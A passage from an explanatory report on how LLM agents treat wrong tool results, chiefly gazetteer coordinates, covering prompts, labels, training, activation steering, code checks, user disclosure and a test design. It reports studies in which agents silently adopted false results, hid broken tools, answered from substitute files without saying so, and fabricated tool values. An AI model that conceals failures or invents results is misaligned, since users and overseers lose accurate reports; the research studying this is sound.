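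An estimate of the source's reliability therefore has to come from outside the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats tool errors as a source of uncertainty separate from the errors that build up over the agent's own steps. A developer can estimate a gazetteer's error rate from audits such as Ahlers's or by testing it on known locations. If 98% of records are accurate enough for a given kind of question, and the agent has no other evidence, its confidence in an answer based on one record should not exceed 98%, even if the model's own confidence is higher. If the answer depends on six such records and their errors are independent, the limit is 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or about 89%.

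Random sampling is one way to combine the two. The tool could return a different plausible point in each of the ten runs, drawn from the candidates and their error radii. If the agent recommends the same clinic every time, the imprecision doesn't matter for that question. If it recommends three different clinics, it needs a better location before it can answer. None of the methods above has been tested in this way, and ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. For a simple distance, ordinary code can do the sampling at almost no cost, so repeated runs make sense only when the model has to make further decisions based on the point.

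## Getting an agent to question its tools

An agent can have every check described so far and still pass on a wrong coordinate if nothing makes it use them. A developer can try to get the agent to use them by changing the prompt, the data a tool returns, the model's training, or the model's internal activations, or by adding ordinary code between the tool and the model. Yang and colleagues tried all of these except ordinary code with the corrupted tools described earlier.

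### Asking in the prompt

Yang and colleagues gave six of their 14 models one extra instruction. A "compare" prompt told the agent to compare the tool's result with its own knowledge and the task before answering. A "verify" prompt applied only when the result conflicted with the model's knowledge or the task. The agent then had to make one different check, such as querying another source, instead of repeating the same query.

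The table shows accuracy when the tool was right and adoption rates when it was not:

| Tool and measure | No extra instruction | Compare | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% |
| Code, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Code, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% |

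The drops in the adoption rate for search are partly an artefact, because the rate counts only runs in which the agent received the false answer, and the prompts changed which runs those were. On questions that counted both with and without the extra instruction, the compare prompt cut adoption by 5.3 percentage points and the verify prompt by 4.0.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In code execution, the verify prompt cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60% to 31% but had no effect on Gemma 4 31B's.

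Almost all of the drop in search accuracy with the compare prompt came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. It probably skipped many searches and answered from memory, where it gets only 42% of the questions right. In the corrupted runs, it received the false answer on only 204 of 418 questions with this prompt, compared with 381 with the verify prompt. With the sub-agent, the drop was spread across more models and occurred mainly in questions about summaries of novels.

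Whether the compare prompt improves overall accuracy depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the agent answered correctly every time the prompt kept it from adopting a wrong result, the prompt would correct 5.3 answers per 100 wrong results and lose 3.3 correct answers per 100 right ones. It would then improve accuracy only if more than 38% of results were wrong. The verify prompt did not measurably reduce accuracy, but if one result in 50 were wrong, it would correct only about one answer in 1,250.

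Both prompts worked best on material the models knew. The verify prompt cut adoption from 22% to 8% for addition, but only from 67% to 59% for logarithms. For papers published after the models' training, it left adoption at 58%. An instruction that applies only when a result conflicts with the model's knowledge can't help much when the model looks up a village it has never heard of.

The experiment may underestimate how much the verify prompt helps, because every follow-up search supported the same false answer. The gain could be larger if the agent could consult an independent map.

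### Why similar prompts gave different results

Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one with reasoning and one without, completed 480 runs with this line. The share of results they treated as a problem rose by 0.6 percentage points without reasoning and 2.5 points with it, but neither change was statistically significant. For silent errors, the share fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

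In the calculator experiment by Sun and colleagues, by contrast, a two-sentence disclaimer that the tool could be wrong and needed verifying made a large difference for some models. These are the shares of sums they got right with the broken calculator when they reasoned step by step:

| Model | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
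| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

Kraishan's explanation is that Sun and colleagues' models judged a single output on request, while his had to notice a problem during a longer task. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. The disclaimer helped most where a model could do the sum but had been copying the calculator, and the two strongest models had little room to improve. Kraishan's agents often received values they could not work out for themselves, such as a fuel level. His standard prompt also told them to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly.

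The instructions also differed in that the verify prompt covers what to do about a conflict, while Kraishan's line covers only looking for one. Noticing a conflict is often not enough, as seen in the Qwen models' reasoning in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test. In Kraishan's data, agents that noticed a fault were somewhat more likely to recover, but the link was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for differences between models.

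The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Kraishan's statistics imply a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for the model without reasoning and 5 for the model with reasoning. Kraishan's study could easily have missed a true gain of 4 points, like that of the verify prompt in search. Most likely, a general warning has a small effect on current agents and a large one only where the model can redo the tool's work.

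Warnings can also make a model doubt correct results. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject each calculator output, a warning made the smaller models much more likely to reject correct ones. In tests on mistakes that a household robot's tools made naturally, the warning changed the models' scores by no more than two points in seven of eight comparisons. A checklist of specific ways the robot's planner could fail did better in one case, raising Gemini's score from 49 to 63 out of 100. For a gazetteer, "check that the point is in the named province" is therefore probably a better instruction than "check the result".

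### Labels on the returned data

A tool can also attach a note on reliability to each result. Yang and colleagues labelled their corrupted search results with a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X), a reliability score, or the word "low" or "high", and told the models to take the label into account. The average adoption rates for the six models were:

| Label | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
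| Reliability "high" | 74.9% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Source Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Source X | 71.1% |
| Reliability "low" | 70.3% |

Even when a result was labelled unreliable, agents repeated its false answer in seven out of ten cases. None of the labels had a significant effect without the instruction to consider them. The researchers labelled only corrupted results, so we don't know how much harm the labels would do when the tool is right.

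More exact information may not help much either. Sun and colleagues gave their models a confidence score for each calculator result, based on how many characters separated it from the true answer. Even this score, which no real tool could provide, added at most two percentage points to the effect of the disclaimer alone when the models reasoned step by step.

These labels left a search agent that distrusted every result with nothing else to use. A gazetteer's labels need not do that, because a point labelled "rounded to the nearest minute" is still usable. The safest option is for the tool to account for the label in its output. For the village whose clinic seems to be 4.6 km away, it can return "3.7 to 5.6 km" instead of a single distance with a warning.

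### Training the model

Yang and colleagues also trained three open models to resist false search results. They tried four methods: imitating successful runs with correct results, imitating those plus runs that resisted a false result, learning from pairs of answers to prefer the one that resisted (DPO), and earning a reward for every correct answer (GRPO). The table gives the change in accuracy with correct results, then the change in adoption, in percentage points:

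| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Imitation, with resistance | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| Preference pairs | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reward | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference pairs lowered adoption in all three models, though for two of them the change was within the margin of error. In another test, a smaller Gemma model learned from a teacher model's responses to partly corrupted results. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 93% to between 59% and 73%, and its adoption rate rose slightly.

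The training sets had only 64 examples of resistance and 327 preference pairs, so the results are weak evidence of what a company could achieve with far more data. Qwen generated the imitation examples and preference pairs, which may be why imitation did the most damage to the other two models. Kraishan cites a training method called PALADIN that raised recovery from tool execution errors from 24% to 90%, though such errors usually come with a message. Most people who build agents on a commercial model can't retrain it anyway, and they depend on what its maker has trained it to do.

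### What model makers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models should behave. It classes tool results, search results and reports from sub-agents as "conversational inputs", which Claude should evaluate with good judgement. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", and should be skeptical of unreliable websites. Claude should treat any instructions inside such inputs as information and does not have to obey them.

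A gazetteer falls between these two examples. GeoNames is well established, but much of its content came from sources of uneven quality. An agent using the "clear evidence" standard would catch a Californian town placed in China but miss a village placed 5.5 km from its true position. Almost any standard that relies on the model noticing something odd would have the same problem.

According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model can reduce the impact of its errors by avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rule from an earlier version of the spec that models should assume tool outputs contain untrusted data and treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec's chain of command as a framework for deciding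 which instructions apply.

These rules protect an agent against instructions in web pages. A record with the wrong longitude contains no instructions, so a model could follow the rules perfectly and still use the incorrect coordinates. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### Reading and changing activations

While a model reads a tool result, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell from these numbers whether a code result was correct or corrupted, using only runs in which the model had accepted the result. The probe scored 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 31B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' activations therefore differed between correct and corrupted results even when their answers showed no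 doubt.

That doesn't necessarily mean the models "knew" the result was wrong. Multiplying a short result by an arbitrary factor gives it extra decimals, and the probe may have picked up on differences like that. Even if the probe did detect a conflict with the model's own estimate, there would be no such conflict for a village the model doesn't know.

The researchers then tried steering. They took the average difference between the activations for corrupted and correct results, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it wrote. On 100 test problems, mild steering of Qwen3-30B cut adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy with corrupted results from 23% to 29%, without reducing accuracy when the tool was right. The strongest setting cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%.

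The other models gained less. Mild steering of GPT-OSS-20B lowered adoption by four points and raised accuracy by one. For Gemma, it lowered adoption by three points but cut accuracy with corrupted results from 17% to 7%. Steering Gemma the opposite way raised that accuracy to as much as 36%, so the direction that separates good results from bad ones does not simply raise or lower skepticism.

A developer could instead use the probe as an alarm that triggers a program to request a second source. This would not affect the model's writing, but nobody has tested it on places, and it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally don't provide.

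### Checks in ordinary code

Kraishan recommends validating each value as it enters the agent's context. A program that does this checks every result, whichever model the agent uses and however long the task has become. Testing whether a point lies in the stated country takes a fraction of a second and adds text to the prompt only if the point fails the test.

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of check on search results. For each query, their program drew two results independently and compared the words in them. If the overlap was at least half, it passed the result on to the agent. Otherwise, it reported that there were no results. The program never let a corrupted result through in the three settings they measured.

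The program rejected many correct results because the second draw was bad. It rejected about 30% of correct results when 30% of all results were corrupted, and about 70% when 70% were corrupted. Overall, it accepted 51% of results in the first case and 8% in the second, close to the chance that both draws are correct (0.7² = 49% and 0.3² = 9%).

The method also works only if errors vary from one draw to the next. Two identical GeoNames queries would return the same point even if it was wrong, so a useful version would need an independent second source.

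A program can detect faults that affect a whole service, such as swapped coordinates, by regularly looking up a few places whose positions it knows. A similar test, even one as simple as 1 + 1, would have immediately exposed Yang and colleagues' broken code executor.

### What the agent does after rejecting a result

Despite its perfect record against corrupted results, Zhang and colleagues' program helped one model and harmed another. The table shows the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the effect of a prompt warning that tool results might be unreliable:

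| Method and model | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Program, Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning, Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Warning, Llama 3.1 8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |

When the program rejects a result, the agent has to rely on its memory. Without evidence, Qwen scores 22.3 on these questions and Llama 2.9. The same pattern appeared within Qwen's answers. With 70% of results corrupted, the program raised Qwen's success rate by 50 percentage points on questions Qwen could answer without evidence and lowered it by 5 points on the rest. Zhang and colleagues treat this comparison as suggestive because the results did not consistently meet the threshold they set in advance.

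A formula makes the trade-off clearer. Let e be the share of results that are wrong, s the share of wrong results that a check catches, f the share of correct results it rejects, and b the chance that the fallback is right. If the fallback is equally good in both cases, the check improves accuracy when:

e × s × b > (1 − e) × f × (1 − b)

The left side is the wrong answers it repairs, and the right side is the correct answers it spoils. Suppose one record in 50 is wrong by enough to matter and the check catches 60% of these:

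| Chance that the fallback is right | Highest false alarm rate at which the check still helps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 0.3% |

Kraishan's agents reported a problem with 59% of silent errors and 27% of correct results. If an agent doubted results at those rates, discarding them would help only if its fallback were right at least 96% of the time, and an agent with a fallback that accurate would have little need for the gazetteer.

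Under the formula, the agent discards every record that fails the check, but this is rarely necessary with place data. The agent can keep the record, look up the place in an independent source and compare the two. A false alarm then results in one more lookup rather than the loss of a correct answer. If there is no second source, the agent can ask for the user's location or give a less precise answer.

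### Dividing the work between code and model

These numbers suggest that any test a developer can write down is better run in code. Even with the best prompt, 30% of corrupted code results remained in the final answers, although the models could solve most of the problems themselves. A rule in code catches every record that breaks it. Code should therefore check for impossible coordinates, points outside the stated country and coordinates on whole minutes. It should also calculate distances and compare two sources' points. A rule that raises many false alarms, such as one requiring a place's rectangle to fit inside its region's, should only trigger another lookup.

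The model is needed where the evidence is in ordinary language. It can infer that a user who mentions "the coast road" can't mean a village in the mountains, or that a record called Fish Pond may not describe a town. It can also assess whether a two-kilometre error would change the answer, and choose which question to ask the user.

An agent probably judges a tool's output better when asked about it in a separate, narrow question than when given a standing instruction in a long prompt. GPT-4 got only 76% of sums right with a broken calculator, but when Sun and colleagues asked it only whether to accept the calculator's output, it was right 92% of the time without any warning. They also suggest, but did not test, having the model write down its own answer first and compare it with the tool's in a second call.

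For places, the program could ask the model which country and province the user probably means before showing it the record, then compare its answer with the record in code. If the two don't match, the program could withhold the distance until the agent has consulted a second source, so that the agent can't notice the conflict and then ignore it. Asking the model first adds a call to each lookup, so it makes most sense where a wrong answer would do real harm.

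## Telling the user what is doubtful

### Agents rarely pass on their doubts

An agent can notice a problem and still not tell the user. Yang and colleagues examined 25,659 final answers in which agents had repeated false content from a search or a code executor, and found a warning in 1,085 (4.2%). One model, Muse Glimmer, wrote 727 of those warnings. Without that model, the rate falls to 1.5%. Only statements that something was wrong, unverified or inconsistent counted as warnings, so phrases like "according to the search results" and "approximately" were excluded.

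The agents often stayed silent about conflicts they had noticed. The two Qwen models that often noticed conflicts in the arithmetic test also did so in search, in 50 to 59% of such runs. Across both tools, they mentioned a conflict in 1,240 of 1,929 runs with plausible errors, and warned the user in 13. These figures overstate how often the models noticed a real conflict, because they include remarks about rounding or formatting, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

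The required answer format may be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues' agents had to end with a line containing only a short answer. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on tasks they could not properly complete, for example because every tool for reading a file was broken. On average, the agents failed to report the broken tools in 62.5% of cases. When the researchers removed the format requirement for three models, the share of unreported problems fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5%, and from 87.5% to 52.5%. A developer whose agent must return a bare number or a pair of coordinates should therefore add a field for doubts.

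Guo and colleagues also placed a readable file with a similar name next to one the agents could not open. In 54% of cases, the agents answered from the substitute without telling the user. An agent does the same kind of thing when a gazetteer has no record of a village and it returns the centre of the district without saying so.

### Asking for disclosure

Yang and colleagues tested a "disclose" prompt on six models. If important evidence was inconsistent, the agent had to state the competing claims and the basis for each, then explain which one it used and why. Adoption of false content fell only slightly, from 75.4% to 72.0% for search, from 39.0% to 38.0% for the sub-agent, and from 40.2% to 38.6% for code. But adoption is the wrong measure for this prompt, because an answer that repeats a false value and warns about it still counts as adoption. Yang and colleagues do not report whether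 the prompt produced more warnings.

Guo and colleagues had more success telling models not to guess and to report anomalies. This reduced the share of unreported problems from 64–83% to 25–50%, depending on the model. Most of the problems in their tasks were obvious, such as an unreadable file.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a more effective instruction. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made the tool return nothing usable. They called a response dishonest if it gave a value the tool had not supplied, passed on an unusable one as the answer, or blamed an invented policy. Across 688 questions, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

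| Tool result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Error message | 0.0% |
| "ok", value cut off | 3.5% |
| "ok", empty | 8.1% |
| "ok", needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "ok", outdated or unavailable | 18.6% |
| "ok", corrupted | 23.3% |
| "ok", redacted | 45.3% |

Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to begin each answer with a status line reading OK or FAILED. The model had to write FAILED if the result was an error, empty, redacted, unreadable or of the wrong shape. Dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. An instruction that only told the model to verify the result left the rate at 6.5%. They conclude that the status line works because it gives the model a permitted alternative to answering.

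The 0.0% for error messages seems to contradict the findings of Guo and colleagues, whose agents also received error messages and usually hid them. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Many of their questions offered a choice of answers, so an agent could guess, but an agent can't plausibly guess a bank balance. Place lookups fall in between, since a model may be able to estimate a town's location and use that estimate without telling the user that the search failed.

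Every tool result in the status-line experiment was unusable, so we don't know how often the line would make a model reject a good result. The tools were simulated, and most of the results come from one old model. In shorter tests, the line also reduced dishonesty under the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28% to 6%.

### Why a status line misses silent errors

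A village record with the wrong longitude is a usable value by the instruction's definition, because it is not empty, redacted or unreadable. The model should therefore write OK. The line could even do harm if a user took OK to mean that someone had checked the coordinates.

The program that passes results to the model is better placed to set the status. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning hidden failures into explicit errors before they reach the model, but they did not test this. For places, the program could replace the point 0, 0 with "not found". When a geocoder returns a county for a swamp search, the program could report "no swamp found, only the county".

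Many gazetteer records are usable but imprecise, so two statuses are not enough. Only one of 5,111 responses in Sethi and colleagues' experiment gave a value with a caveat, which suggests that models don't readily do this on their own. A third status, such as "usable, position within 1.3 km", would give them a way to do it, though this is also untested.

### What a useful disclosure contains

Guo and colleagues call it an under-researched question what an agent must tell users to keep them adequately informed. For a place lookup, five things seem most useful:

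- **The source and its date.** The date matters most for things that close or move, such as clinics.
- **What the agent checked.** "I found no second source" tells the user that a large error is still possible.
- **What disagreed.** If two sources put a village 6 km apart, the user may know which is right.
- **How far off the answer could be**, in kilometres or minutes rather than as a confidence score.
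- **Whether this changes the decision.** If it doesn't, the agent can usually leave out the other four.

The agent should also name the place it assumed, as in "El Triángulo, in Malvinas Argentinas", so that the user can object if it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answered 471 questions that left out necessary context. Of those answers, 52% were wrong, and only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the gap.

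Take the earlier example of the village with rounded coordinates and a clinic at a computed distance of 4.6 km. If an aid worker asks whether there is a clinic within 5 km in a straight line, the agent could answer in three ways:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare | "Yes, the nearest clinic is 4.6 km away." |
| Blanket disclaimer | "Yes, the nearest clinic is 4.6 km away. Location data may contain errors, so please verify important information." |
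| Specific | "Probably, but I can't confirm it. GeoNames gives only a rounded position for the village, so the clinic could be 3.7 to 5.6 km away. I found no second source for the village. The clinic is on the health ministry's 2026 list. A GPS reading from the village would settle it." |

Rounding alone will make the bare answer wrong about 30% of the time. The blanket disclaimer makes no practical difference, because the same sentence would accompany a clinic 500 metres away. The aid worker can see from the specific answer that the village is a borderline case and what to ask for. The range covers only the rounding, so the answer also needs the sentence about a second source, in case the village's point is shifted, as some are on the Honduran coast.

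If the computed distance to the nearest clinic is 12 km, it is enough for the agent to answer, "No, the nearest is about 12 km away." The word "about" and the lack of a decimal show that the distance is approximate.

### How people respond to stated doubt

The best evidence that targeted warnings help comes from a puzzle experiment with 210 people. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed participants recorded sessions in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI chose one. Participants decided whether to accept the AI's move or step in. Most could not see the board and had to rely on the AI's message:

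| What participants had to go on | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message with an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with doubt stated on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with doubt stated when the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

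An exact description alone helped people catch more errors without rejecting more correct moves. An agent using a gazetteer can do the same in a few words by naming the matched record, with its type and region.

Statements of doubt worked well when the researchers used the right answers to place them. When the model's own uncertainty triggered them, people accepted 7 percentage points fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but also 18 points fewer correct ones. If these rates held for a tool that is wrong once in 50 lookups, people would question about 180 more correct answers in every 1,000, and only one or two more wrong ones. The real numbers would differ, because almost two-thirds of the moves in this experiment were wrong and the model expressed doubt in about half of all cases. But poor targeting also appears in *Wrong with Confidence*, where 75% of wrong answers contained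 no expression of doubt, and the presence of one distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance.

This is a good reason to base warnings on checks in code, such as the test for whole minutes, rather than on how unsure the model sounds.

Confidence scores have done less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Some saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw the uncertain words highlighted. None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often (73% against 67% with no display). Scores for each step reduced the share of questions on which people opened a source link from 56% to 32%, perhaps because the scores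 themselves felt like a check. An agent that lists its checks in detail could have the same effect, which is another reason to keep the list short.

Explaining the uncertainty may not change much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who read why an AI was uncertain were, on average, exactly as confident in their decisions as people who got no explanation.

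None of these experiments tested answers that give a range in kilometres or suggest a next step. The case for the specific answer therefore rests partly on the puzzle results and partly on the aid worker's ability to act on that answer.

### Warnings that appear too often

People stop paying attention to frequent warnings. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of security notifications, reports that in most earlier measurements, users dismissed these notifications more often than they should have. Healthcare providers override between 49 and 96% of automatic alerts, according to research cited in *Project Hermes* (2026). Constant disclaimers from an AI may even backfire, since people can read them as a sign of honesty, as *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out.

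Users can respond well to fewer, better-chosen interruptions. *Project Hermes* describes a health-monitoring system that asked users a question only when it detected a meaningful signal, which was less than once a day. Users answered 78% of the questions over 60 days. *Safety Nudges* (2026) similarly recommends prioritizing serious concerns and limiting repetition, but notes that only longer trials can show whether people keep paying attention.

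An agent that warned about every record whose coordinates are in whole minutes would have warned about 77% of populated places in Honduras in 2013. It could instead warn only when rounding could change the answer, which for a 5 km limit means when the computed distance is between about 4 and 6 km. If the distances users ask about are spread evenly between 0 and 20 km, 10% of them fall in that range. The share of answers with a warning would then drop from 77% to about 8% (10% of 77%).

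### Who carries the burden

A critic could object that disclosure makes the user responsible for the agent's mistakes. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) offers evidence for this worry. People searched for information with a chatbot, and when it was wrong, those who trusted it more did worse and those who knew more about chatbots did better. A general request to verify the answer is probably most helpful to people who would have checked anyway.

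Disclosure also does not help people who never see it. MaxMind's database gave an accuracy radius for its point in Pretoria, but the family whose garden it marked had no part in the lookups that led strangers to their door.

The objection is right about blanket disclaimers and about any check the agent could have done itself. If the answer matters and the agent can query a second source with one call, it should do so instead of telling the user to. The objection is weaker when the user knows something that no database records. For example, someone standing in El Triángulo knows which place of that name they mean, and the agent can ask them in a few seconds.

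### When to warn, ask or decline

After its checks, an agent can work through these rules in order:

1. **Answer plainly** if every remaining position and candidate place leads to the same decision. Round the figure to match the data.
2. **Ask** if the decision depends on something the user probably knows. One question that names the options is better than a general request for more detail.
3. **Warn** if the user can't settle it but an uncertain answer is still useful. Put the doubt at the start, give the range and suggest a next step.
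4. **Decline** to give the doubtful part if acting on a wrong answer could do serious harm, or if the evidence favours no answer. Give the rest, and say where the user can find what is missing.

An agent should rarely decline to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users may prefer a less reliable answer over a refusal, and that explanations make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for repeated ones. An agent that only has an old list of hospitals should not send an injured person to one of them, but it can still give the emergency number and the name of the nearest large town.

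An agent that has found and corrected an error doesn't need to warn the user if the answer is now sound, but it should log the error for the developer. The agents in the ICML 2026 study often reached the right answer without mentioning the false result. If nobody records such cases, the faulty entry will still be there for the next user.

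## Testing an agent's skepticism toward a gazetteer

None of the experiments on over-trust planted coordinate errors of different sizes in a gazetteer, so a developer who wants to know how an agent treats wrong place records has to test the agent. The test described here needs about 200 places and 4,000 runs. Most of its parts come from published experiments, but nobody seems to have combined them to test an agent on place records.

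### Preparing the records

1. Choose 200 places whose gazetteer records have a known fault, such as rounded coordinates, a point in the sea or a railway siding listed as a town. Take them from the country where the agent will work.
2. Establish the true position and type of each place without the gazetteer, for example from a GPS reading, a satellite image or property records. Two people should do this separately and drop the places they can't agree on.
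3. Write a corrected twin of each record. Change only the faulty fields and keep the same format, so that the agent can't tell the two apart by their appearance.
4. Make four more copies of each corrected record and plant one error in each: a shift of 1 km, a shift of 20 km, a point in the wrong country, or the wrong feature class.
5. Write two questions for each place. One asks how far it is from a hospital at stated coordinates, and the other asks whether anyone lives there. Use the second for errors in feature class.

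The corrected version of Florencia's entry, for example, would have coordinates from a satellite image, the code for a section of a city, and Tegucigalpa as its parent.

A planted shift should move the village directly towards the hospital or away from it. If the hospital is 10 km away, moving the village 1 km sideways changes the distance by only 50 metres. The new point should also be on land and, where possible, in the right province, or a simple border check will catch it.

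### Running the test

Each place goes through four kinds of run, each in a new conversation:

| What the agent gets | What the run measures |
|---|---|
| The correct record | False alarms |
| A faulty record | Adoption and detection |
| A search that finds nothing | Whether the agent admits that it found nothing |
| No search tool | What the model knows from memory |

The third kind of run, though easy to leave out, is worth including because agents do invent results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0 to 42.5% of cases, depending on the model. This happened largely because the program let a model write a tool call and a final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the call.

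The runs with a record should come in three versions: one with no second source, one with a second source that copied the first, and one with an independent second source. The copy repeats any error, while the independent source gives the true position to within a few hundred metres. The tool descriptions should say where each source got its data, so that the agent has a fair chance of recognising the copy. Six records for each of 200 places in three versions make 3,600 runs, and the other two conditions add 400.

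Offering an independent source doesn't guarantee that the agent will see it in time. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, tested five agents with an airline tool that reported a successful change to a booking but had not made it. The agents could find this out by reading the booking again. In 101 of 141 runs, they relied on the false report:

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs |
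|---|---|
| Before relying on the report | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The agent saw evidence against the false result and still relied on it in only the first 17 runs. In the other 84, it had not checked in time, which calls for a different remedy. When the researchers removed a cue to read the booking back, the agent went from relying on the false report in 76 of 115 runs to relying on it in all 115. The test should therefore record when the agent consults the second source and use the same prompts and tool descriptions as the finished product.

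### What to score

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Share of faulty-record runs whose answer follows from the wrong point or type |
| Override | The same share, counting only places the model gets right without the tool |
| Detection | Share of faulty-record runs in which the agent says the record may be wrong, or rejects it |
| False alarms | Share of correct-record runs in which the agent does the same |
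| Useful verification | Share of faulty-record runs in which the agent consults an independent source before it answers |
| Disclosure | Share of answers based on a wrong record that name the actual problem |
| Final error | Distance in kilometres between the point the agent used and the true one |
| Cost | Tool calls, time and money per answer, and questions put to the user |

A program can score adoption for the distance questions by calculating the distance from the true point and from the wrong point, then checking which one the agent's answer matches. The override rate makes sense only for the larger errors, because a model can rarely place a village from memory to within a few hundred metres, as it would have to in the 1 km test to count as knowing the village's position.

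Scoring for disclosure should give no credit for a general disclaimer. *GeoFaham* (2026), which evaluates a system for analysing disasters, uses a suitable rule. It penalises both unsupported confidence and generic statements of uncertainty that don't identify the actual limitation.

Final error is best reported as a median, together with the share of answers more than 5 km off, because one village placed on the wrong continent would dominate an average. Pass rates alone can also hide how close an agent's results were. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), by Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, the best agent got 32.7% of mapping tasks right within strict tolerances but scored 0.66 out of 1 for how close its results were.

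### Why detection alone misleads

An agent that doubted every record would detect every error. The detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate and the share of records that are wrong in practice.

Suppose 5% of records are wrong, and an agent catches 60% of them but also doubts 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 records, 50 are wrong and the agent catches 30. It also doubts 95 of the 950 good records. Only 30 of its 125 alarms are right, or 24%. In general, if p is the share of wrong records, s the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

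ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The same agent looks much better in a test with as many wrong records as right ones:

| Share of records that are wrong | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 2% | 11% |

If 5% of a gazetteer's records were wrong, an agent with the detection and false alarm rates that Kraishan measured for silent errors would be right in only 10% of its alarms. At that error rate, an agent that detects 60% of errors would need a false alarm rate of about 3% for half of its alarms to be right.

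Whether a low share of justified alarms is a problem depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only triggers one more lookup, the agent in the example makes 125 extra lookups per 1,000 questions to catch 30 errors, which may be worthwhile. If each alarm produces a warning, users will see about three needless warnings for every justified one and will probably start to ignore them.

### How much 200 places can show

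If an agent detects 60% of the errors in 200 places, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 7 percentage points. A test of this size can distinguish a careful agent from a careless one, but it can't measure small improvements.

Testing both versions of an agent on the same places makes it easier to tell whether a change improved detection. Suppose a new prompt raises detection from 60% to 68%. If the developer tested each prompt on a different set of 200 places, the difference would have a margin of error of more than 9 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. If both prompts were tested on the same 200 places, their results might differ on only 40, with only the new prompt succeeding on 28 and only the old one on 12. The margin of error would then be about 6 points, and the improvement would probably be real. Corrected twins have the same advantage, because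 each place is compared with itself.

Repeating a run reduces random variation but doesn't add places. Three runs on each of 200 villages still give a sample of 200 villages, so the developer should average the runs for each village before calculating the margin of error.

### Tests that reward trust and tests that reward doubt

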